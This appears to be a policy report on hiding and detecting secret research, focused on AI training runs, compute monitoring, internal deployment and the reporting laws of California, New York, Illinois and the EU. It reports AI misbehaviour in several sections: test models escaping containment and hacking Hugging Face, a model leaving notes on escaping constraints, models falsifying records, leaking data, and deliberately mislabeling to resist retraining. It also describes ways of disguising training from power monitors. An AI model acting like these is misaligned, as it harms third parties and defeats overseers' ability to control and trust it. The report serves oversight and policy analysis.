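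The wish for credit also brings secret research into the open. A researcher who expects every journal to reject the work may decide not to do the experiment, which is the best outcome. But one who has already done it has less reason to tell anyone, so the data may stay hidden, along with any evidence that participants were harmed. No journal published He Jiankui's paper, so scientists have never had a full account of what the editing did to the children's DNA.

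The older cases show that a published record can help expose abusive research, but may achieve little on its own. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher identified 22 abusive studies in a famous article. He could find them because medical journals had printed them, though they seem to have drawn no objections until he wrote. The articles on Tuskegee had also drawn few objections, but outsiders had no chance to object to the Guatemala experiments, which were unpublished.

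A journal's threat to refuse publication can deter only people who have not yet done the work. Once the work is done, refusing to publish it may withhold useful data, but researchers will stop believing the threat if journals keep making exceptions for interesting results. The threat also means little to an intelligence agency or to a company that plans to sell a procedure.

One option is to release the data without giving the researchers credit. Something like this happened after the Zurich experiment on Reddit, when the team's draft paper went offline but other researchers could still study the bots' comments in the moderators' archive. An editor who receives an unethical medical paper could similarly refuse to print it but send it to the relevant regulator and the researcher's employer. That would break the usual confidentiality of peer review, so journals would need to announce the policy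 in advance, and some researchers would then never submit. Publishing the data is also harder in medicine than it was on Reddit, where the comments had been public from the start. Patients may not want strangers to identify them, and the researcher may hold the only complete copy of the data.

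## Is AI research easier to hide than other sensitive research?

A small AI experiment is easier to hide than most of the research described so far, because it needs no patients, pathogens or laboratory. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can often find the building where it happens. But they can't tell from the outside what the company is training or why.

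### Safeguards that AI research rarely triggers

Training a model or testing how well it writes code usually involves no human subjects as US federal rules define them, so no review board has to approve it. The Zurich team went to an ethics committee because it wanted to test AI on Reddit users. A company that tested a persuasive model only on other models would not have had that reason to seek review.

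The leading AI companies raise their money privately, so conditions on research grants don't bind them. Training a model requires no regulated organisms, and the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biology mostly excludes purely computational work. AI researchers don't need a licence or membership in a professional society. Some states now have reporting laws for the largest developers, but these laws don't cover most AI research.

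Companies don't have to publish either. They can use a new model internally for months, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of such use as limited. Companies disclose some of this work because they want credit for it, as academic scientists do, but they can choose which results to publicise. In May 2026 OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's achievements in mathematics. It did not disclose until two months later that the same model had ignored instructions and posted its test results on the internet, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

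Commercial secrecy also makes a hidden project look ordinary to the people working near it. A nurse might wonder why a doctor was hiding a procedure from the ethics committee, but an engineer at an AI company expects other teams to keep their work confidential.

The largest AI projects are harder to hide than a biology laboratory like the one in Reedley, which fitted into a warehouse. A company training a leading model has to buy or rent scarce chips, find a large supply of electricity and spend a lot of money, and each of these involves outsiders who may keep records.

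AI researchers also move between rival companies and take a good idea of what their old employer was doing with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, two of which include monitoring where researchers work. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and disappeared from public view, rivals might suspect a secret project, as Flerov did when the nuclear physicists stopped publishing.

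### How much computing does a large model need?

The usual yardstick for AI computing is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group tracks data centres, puts the chip's peak speed at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The more precise 16-bit arithmetic halves this speed. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 40 percent of the peak as an example of what a training run achieves. That leaves about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

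chip-days = total operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

A training run of 10^26 operations, the line that California's law draws for frontier developers, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That means 29,000 chips for 100 days. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate 29,000 chips would draw 35 megawatts, or roughly 40 with the networking and other equipment that Epoch AI allows for. Cooling would add more. Epoch AI also estimates that data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which gives the last column here:

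| Total operations | Chip-days | H100s needed for 100 days | Power before cooling | Cost of building the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $1.5 billion |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | 29 | 40 kilowatts | $1.5 million |

The smaller project would run on four ordinary eight-chip servers and use about as much electricity as 37 homes. Many companies and universities own that much equipment, and anyone else can rent it.

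Large projects may be easier to hide than these figures suggest. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly halve the number of chips needed. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would take about 290 days.

Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the requirement falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^23 in a little over six years. Researchers who start from someone else's finished model already need much less computing, because they do only the additional training. A limit based on the size of training runs could therefore miss dangerous work even if everyone obeyed it.

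### Can outsiders find an undeclared site?

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The database consists mostly of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI usually learns of them from news reports, company announcements or earlier research, and then looks for permits and images.

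The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding an unknown site or seeing what happens inside a finished one. Its best example of a discovery from the air comes from a site that was already publicly known, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2025 a plane photographed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

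Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that. By this standard, a 40-megawatt site should be visible. Epoch AI says it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. The two positions are compatible because an analyst who already suspects a building can learn far more from a picture than one who is searching a whole country.

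Electricity records could help inspectors decide which buildings to examine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, notes that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence, and that inspectors could visit any site using an unusual amount of power. But ordinary data centres also use a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use. Those figures are at least two years old, but they show how a developer could hide AI chips in what looks like an ordinary data centre.

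A developer could also split the 10^26 run among six sites with about 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart think a 6-megawatt site is probably too small to find by its power use. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips must exchange results over slower connections, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to break an agreement might accept a 30 percent increase in cost.

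Splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't hide their purchase. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that, under one proposed set of international limits, illicitly training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million, and training with 10^26 operations would cost several billion. Investigators who follow payments and orders therefore have a good chance of noticing such a project, and finding one site could lead them to the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers may know about a hidden data centre.

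Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so their sales are easier to track than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A secret project with 29,000 chips would need less than 1 percent of those 4.5 million.

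When researchers rent chips, the cloud company that owns them may also notice the work. Governments could require cloud companies to identify large customers and ask what they are doing, but only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks. Cloud companies may also fail to notice misuse. Amazon Web Services hosted operations that used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, and shut down NSO's accounts in 2021 only after an Amnesty International investigation exposed them, according to the Baker Institute (2025). A customer renting 29 chips for 100 days would be harder to notice than one renting 29,000, because thousands of other customers would look similar.

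| Project | Satellite images | Power records | Chip sales | Cloud-customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 run at a new site | Likely to reveal the site | Likely to reveal the site | Likely to reveal the buyer | No use if the developer owns the chips |
| 10^26 run in the developer's known data centre | Reveal only the site | Might reveal training, with a special meter | Reveal only who owns the chips | No use |
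| 10^26 run spread over six small sites | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Could reveal the total purchase | Could help if the developer rents |
| 10^26 run on rented chips | Reveal only the cloud company's site | Might reveal training, with a special meter | Reveal only the cloud company | Likely to reveal the customer |
| 10^23 experiment | No use | No use | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |

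These checks therefore work best for catching a newcomer or a government that builds a large undeclared site. A leading AI company has little need for such a site, since it can run a secret project in a known data centre.

### Can a power meter reveal hidden training?

In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. The power use of the whole site rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the site's electricity supply could detect this cycle.

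They simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be running finished models for users (inference). With five minutes of readings, their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. It raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases where the operator was telling the truth.

The simulated operators then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only one, varying enormously how much work the chips did in each cycle, defeated the method. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. If that held at 10^26 operations, the operator would need between 56,000 and 106,000 H100s instead of 29,000, which would make the purchase harder to hide.

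The results all come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues also cite a method that reads measurements from the chips. It identified training with 98 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases once the operator disguised them. The new method may therefore not work as well in a real data centre with a determined opponent.

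Installing the meter also requires either a law or the company's consent, and it would show only that the site was training something. That would be valuable under an agreement that banned large training runs, but much less useful at a company that openly trains models every day and wants to hide what one of them is for.

### Does AI reduce the number of people who must know?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do work that once needed a large staff. The best-known example involves Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians proved in the 1990s. In August 2026, Anthropic set dozens of agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents finished in 11 days after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. The Next Web's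 *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task.

Anthropic later described the agents as working under one researcher, which is a fair description of the supervision but leaves out other people involved. Anthropic says in its account of the project that a small team started it, and DAPLab names four people who built the platform the agents used. Still, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the agents.

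Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had done something similar alone. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux kernel.

Both tasks suited agents unusually well because the agents' work could be tested quickly. Lean checked each of the Fermat agents' proofs, and Carlini's agents could test their compiler by running it. In another experiment, Anthropic asked teams of agents to build an online fantasy game and found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another. Secret research with no quick test of success may still need several people who understand it.

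AI could also make research easier to hide by reducing the number of people needed for more ordinary work. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's statement that one internal model made its staff four times as productive on average. If such a gain let 15 people do the work of 60, the group's chance of exposing its secret in the Grimes model would fall to about a quarter of what it was. But the company might instead keep all 60 people and attempt something four times as large.

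People other than the researchers also know about the research, including those who allocate the chips and those who pay for them, and security staff may read the agents' logs. A 10^26 run would take 29,000 chips away from colleagues who wanted them, and they would probably ask why. They would hardly notice sixteen agents writing code. AI therefore makes small projects easier to keep within a small group, but the largest ones still need many people to cooperate, even if few of them know the purpose.

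### Exclusive access to advanced AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to seize power have always needed many helpers, who can refuse or warn someone. AI that could do the helpers' work would remove this obstacle. The leaders of an AI company or government project might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers. They might also build systems that appeared to serve everyone but were secretly loyal to them.

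The argument is about coups, but its first steps apply equally to secret research. A laboratory director who wants to run a forbidden experiment needs assistants, and any of them might object. There is some evidence that AI assistants would object less. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had 600 people instruct either a human or an AI agent in a task where false reporting earned money at a charity's expense. The study builds on earlier experiments in which people were more willing to request misconduct from an AI agent than from a human, and the AI was more likely to comply. They conclude that observers who can report the misconduct can contain the harm, which suggests that it matters whether any human observers remain.

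One objection to Davidson and his colleagues is that exclusive access is hard to keep. A company gains little from a powerful model that hardly anyone is allowed to use. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said its staff used its Mythos model widely late in development, which means many employees knew what it could do. Competitors also tend to catch up within months, which leaves a small group little time to exploit a lead.

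Another objection is that the AI might refuse to take part. Companies train their models to turn down harmful requests, but Transformer points out that researchers often test versions without those restrictions. People with access to such versions may therefore be the best placed to run a secret project.

The proposed remedies include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing the most capable systems among several independent groups. Wider sharing would create more witnesses but also give more people a chance to steal or misuse a dangerous system. As an easier first step, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior those employees are. If that number suddenly fell, outsiders would know that a small group might be keeping a model to itself.

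The argument about coups is a forecast that depends on AI systems becoming more capable than people across a wide range of work. But in some programming and mathematics, a few people can already direct work that recently took dozens, which is enough to weaken whistleblowing as a safeguard.

### Could AI systems act as witnesses?

If AI agents replace the assistants who might have reported a secret project, perhaps the agents could report it instead. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a blog post, proposes that AI companies give the systems they use internally a channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it. These systems can read files, messages and logs that no single employee has time to read. In one example, an agent working on training software discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. The agent reports this without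 telling the user.

Current AI models cannot be relied on to expose secret research. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 13 models in a simulated AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers heard the model's concerns and told it to drop the matter. In 20 runs per model, one model sent confidential information outside the company in three runs, six did so in one run each, and six never did, for a total of 9 runs out of 260, or about 3 percent. Many of the models raised the problem with managers, but in a secret project the managers may be the ones hiding it.

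In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an AI assistant to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. Across 13 models, the assistant altered or created records that could hide the evidence in 119 of 260 runs (46 percent). The rate ranged from 0 of 20 runs for two models to 20 of 20 for DeepSeek V4. Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to find failures, so the results do not estimate how often models behave this way at work, but they show that an AI system with access to the evidence may help to destroy it.

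A model may also misreport what it has seen because of what an accurate report would lead to. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, and told them that truthful answers would be used to train future models not to refuse on ethical grounds. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of cases. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 to 3 percent when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. Clearer instructions and an option to decline greatly reduced the mislabeling but did not eliminate it.

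How often models report wrongdoing can change greatly from one version to another. The programmer Simon Willison described a test in May 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 contacted the media about wrongdoing in 80 percent of runs, compared with about 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers now discourage such behaviour. In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and it specifically mentions whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

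There are good reasons for these rules. An AI system may lack the context to know that a strange-looking change is legitimate, and a company with thousands of agents could receive more false alarms than it could investigate. *AIs as Whistleblowers* accepts this and adds that an agent would sometimes need to hide its suspicions from its user, which could let a badly behaved model plan in private. A dishonest employee could also plant evidence to get a colleague into trouble.

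The main weakness of relying on AI agents as witnesses is that the company under suspicion controls them. It chooses which model to use and what the model may read, and it can retrain a model that reports too much or sabotage the reporting channel. Peter Buxtun gave a reporter his documents about the Tuskegee syphilis study after leaving the Public Health Service, but an AI agent normally cannot leave the company that runs it.

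Records of what AI agents did may be more useful than the agents' own reports. People can agree on a secret experiment aloud and leave no record, but they have to instruct an AI agent in a form that a computer can store. An investigator with a log could see who asked for the work and what the agents did, without relying on a model's judgment. The company could delete the log, as the CIA destroyed most of its MKULTRA files, so someone outside the project would need to keep a copy.

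## What must AI developers tell governments about unreleased models?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union (EU) has its own rules. Unlike most of the safeguards described so far, which begin when a researcher applies for something, these summaries are due on a schedule. But developers decide most of what the summaries include, and none of the three state laws expressly requires a company to announce a new model before outsiders can use it.

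### Who has to report, and to whom

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

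A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it deals with models that might get around its oversight. The company must follow its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

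Developers above the computing threshold must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, whatever their revenue. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so it might not cover a secret project that a company runs for the government.

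SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access to a model for testing does not count as deployment.

The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A company funded by investors could train a model above the computing threshold, use it only internally and sell nothing. Unless it had an affiliate with high revenue, it would not have to give the state a framework or regular summaries. It would still have to report incidents, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and have the same gap.

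Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's closely but is stricter in several places. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one. Such copying is one reason California's decisions matter elsewhere. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

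New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. SB 53 has no such register. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

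Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which is the first law to mandate independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the audit checks whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The developer must publish the audit report but may redact it,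 and state officials who request the report may also get a redacted copy.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, although the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. According to METR's comparison of the four sets of rules, the Act applies to developers whose models are, or will be, available in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories share their safety frameworks with the AI Office, report serious incidents to it, and submit a report on each of their most powerful models before putting it on the EU market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about earlier internal use, but perhaps only shortly before the model's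 release.

Meta declined to sign the Code and must show by other means that it complies. Companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models, according to EU guidance quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

| Law | In force | Computing threshold | Who receives the reports | Deadline for incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
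| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 10^26 operations | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
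| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 10^25 operations, with exceptions | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of yearly sales |

For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent of sales is $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, or 0.005 percent of sales. A fine that small would hardly deter a company from hiding something valuable, even if it were certain to be caught. A public lawsuit accusing it of lying about safety might worry it more.

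### What can officials do with a worrying report?

Suppose a company honestly tells California that its newest internal model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and that little prevents its staff from misusing it. SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to inspect the company, demand more information or order it to stop using the model. The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use.

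The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Admitting that a model is dangerous is not grounds for a suit, but if the developer's framework had promised to suspend such a model, the attorney general could seek a fine if the developer kept using it. A developer that promises less is safer from lawsuits, so the law gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

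New York's office will have somewhat more freedom. It can pass summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, must consider sending them to the attorney general, and can write rules requiring further reporting, but it will also have no express power to halt internal use. Illinois officials will have roughly California's powers plus the audits. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has the strongest powers. It can ask for information and access to models, investigate suspected failures and impose much larger fines.

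In July 2026 Transformer published a harsh assessment of the state laws. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told the publication that the laws don't require a company's safety practices to meet any minimum standard. At California's emergency office, a single AI science adviser is responsible for reviewing the risk assessments. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the summaries public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies. Woodside said outsiders now have no way to know what companies are filing.

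The legislature knew that SB 53 did not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures, because a California State Assembly committee analysis noted this. Large developers must file the summaries and may not lie in them, so Transformer goes too far in calling oversight "strictly voluntary". But it is right that SB 53 gives officials almost no way to act on an accurate report of bad practice, and they would have to find the authority in some other law.

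Supporters mainly answer that transparency is a first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the approach as building the evidence for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the bill builds on the "trust, but verify" approach of experts convened by the governor. SB 53 does not include the outside audits that were in Wiener's previous bill, which the governor vetoed. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the new law and that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He was also defending SB 53 against President Trump's push for a uniform national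 policy, which could override it.

The state keeps the reports confidential because the legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The emergency office does not seem to have answered the criticism of its powers. Its page for submitting reports, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the law's statement that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

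Gathering evidence first is sensible for a new law, but someone has to be able to use the evidence. The emergency office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report need only cover critical safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, not the summaries of internal risk. If few events count as incidents, legislators will learn very little from it.

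### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws then in force. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same list.

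| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing death or injury | No. Nobody has reported an injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not. It was a cyberattack, but the known damage is nowhere near $1 billion. |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury. |
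| A model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly. |

The second kind probably requires deaths or damage on the same scale, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of harm that large, and it is hard to see how one could have materialised without it. A lawyer could still argue that any harm from an uncontrolled cyberattack is enough, since the law does not repeat the figures there. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Even if they had, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion to qualify.

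The fourth kind fits best. The model broke into a real company without being instructed to, which is fair evidence of increased risk. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability rather than its willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. Deception is harder to establish, because a model that escapes through a flaw in its enclosure has defeated a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. If the model also disguised its activity from OpenAI's monitors, the company should have reported the incident. OpenAI has the records that would show whether it did, so in practice the developer decides whether its own incident was reportable.

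Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, concluded that the break-in "(seemingly)" would not qualify under any of the three state laws, and that the bar was so high that almost nothing would. He is probably right about the break-in, but the fourth kind may cover stranger and less harmful events. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model used internally had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. If the model was trying to hide the notes from OpenAI and was not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, they might be reportable to California even though they hurt nobody, while an attack on another company probably would not be.

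Wiener has accepted part of this criticism. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that he considered the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake. Correcting it may take time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, but it has no duty to review the definition of an incident.

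New York lawmakers originally chose a broader definition of a reportable incident. National Law Review lists the escape of model weights, the unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of technical controls among the incidents that developers would have had to report. The failure of a test enclosure would probably have qualified. The legislature replaced this definition with California's before the law took effect, but the new office might be able to restore some of it through its power to require additional reporting.

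With a broad definition, an office with one expert could receive hundreds of trivial reports and miss the serious one. A state could avoid most of that by adding a narrower requirement to report whenever a model under test escapes and enters someone else's computer system. Such incidents should be rare, and reporting them would not require anyone to estimate damage or prove deception.

The EU Code is broader than the state laws. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to property. The break-in appears to fit the first category, if that category covers an attack by a company's model on someone else's systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that OpenAI, and Anthropic after similar incidents of its own, told the Commission before going public. Whether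 they were legally obliged to tell it depends on whether the AI Act applies to a model in testing.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October 2026 that some lawyers conclude the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told the site that the rules do not apply during testing. But the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

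The definition does not clearly support this reading, because a model that escapes has not obviously been placed on the market. According to Punto Informatico, the reading could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies. It would also apply only after containment had failed, so officials could penalise a company for an escape but could not require better containment beforehand.

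Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a second argument, from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company's duty to assess risks already applies while it is developing a model, so the Commission could question how the company set up the test. That would make the Act much more useful against hidden dangers, but it would also narrow the exemption.

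The companies have the better argument about a model they never intend to sell in Europe, since the Act would barely apply to it. The Commission's case is stronger for a model being prepared for the EU market, especially if the developer has signed the Code, whose signatories are expected to report incidents throughout a model's life. The Hugging Face case may involve both kinds of model. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, and described only the second as pre-release. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for a version without its safety restrictions.

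Timing may give the companies another defence. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission did not gain the power to enforce them until shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026.

The Commission has not yet taken a formal position. In October 2026, on the advice of a panel of scientific experts, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Those requests already go further than anything SB 53 lets California's emergency office do.

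### A proposal for what the reports should contain

Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap that Woodside complained about by proposing four categories of questions that developers should answer about their internal models. The questions also cover models sold to the public if the company uses them for sensitive work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, because a faulty model could do the same damage in that work whether or not customers can use it.

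**Capabilities.** Developers would explain how their internal models differ from their public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. Officials would see from a sudden jump that a company was pulling ahead in secret. Competitors would see it too, and might learn of a new model long before its release or feel pressed to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers tell regulators first and the public after a short delay, and give figures on computing only in broad terms or in confidence.

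**Usage.** Developers would disclose which tasks the models perform and how long the models work without human direction, which could be anything from seconds to days. They would also disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. These details could reveal trade secrets about how a company builds its models, so the public version might mention only general uses such as coding.

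**Safety measures.** Developers would describe how they monitor their models and whether they have tried to defeat their own monitoring. A detailed answer could help an attacker or a badly behaved model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues say a company can usually safely publish its methods for training a model to behave well, but should describe the specific safeguards that catch violations only to people it trusts.

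**Governance** questions concern which uses the company forbids, which staff have access, and how it responds to incidents. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose may discourage a company from examining its practices too closely, since it would have to report what it found. The CIA managers in Joseph and Poznansky's model had a similar reason to avoid looking closely.

Charnock and colleagues would have companies start by reporting which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much of the training system's code an expert reviews. Companies would submit a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days.

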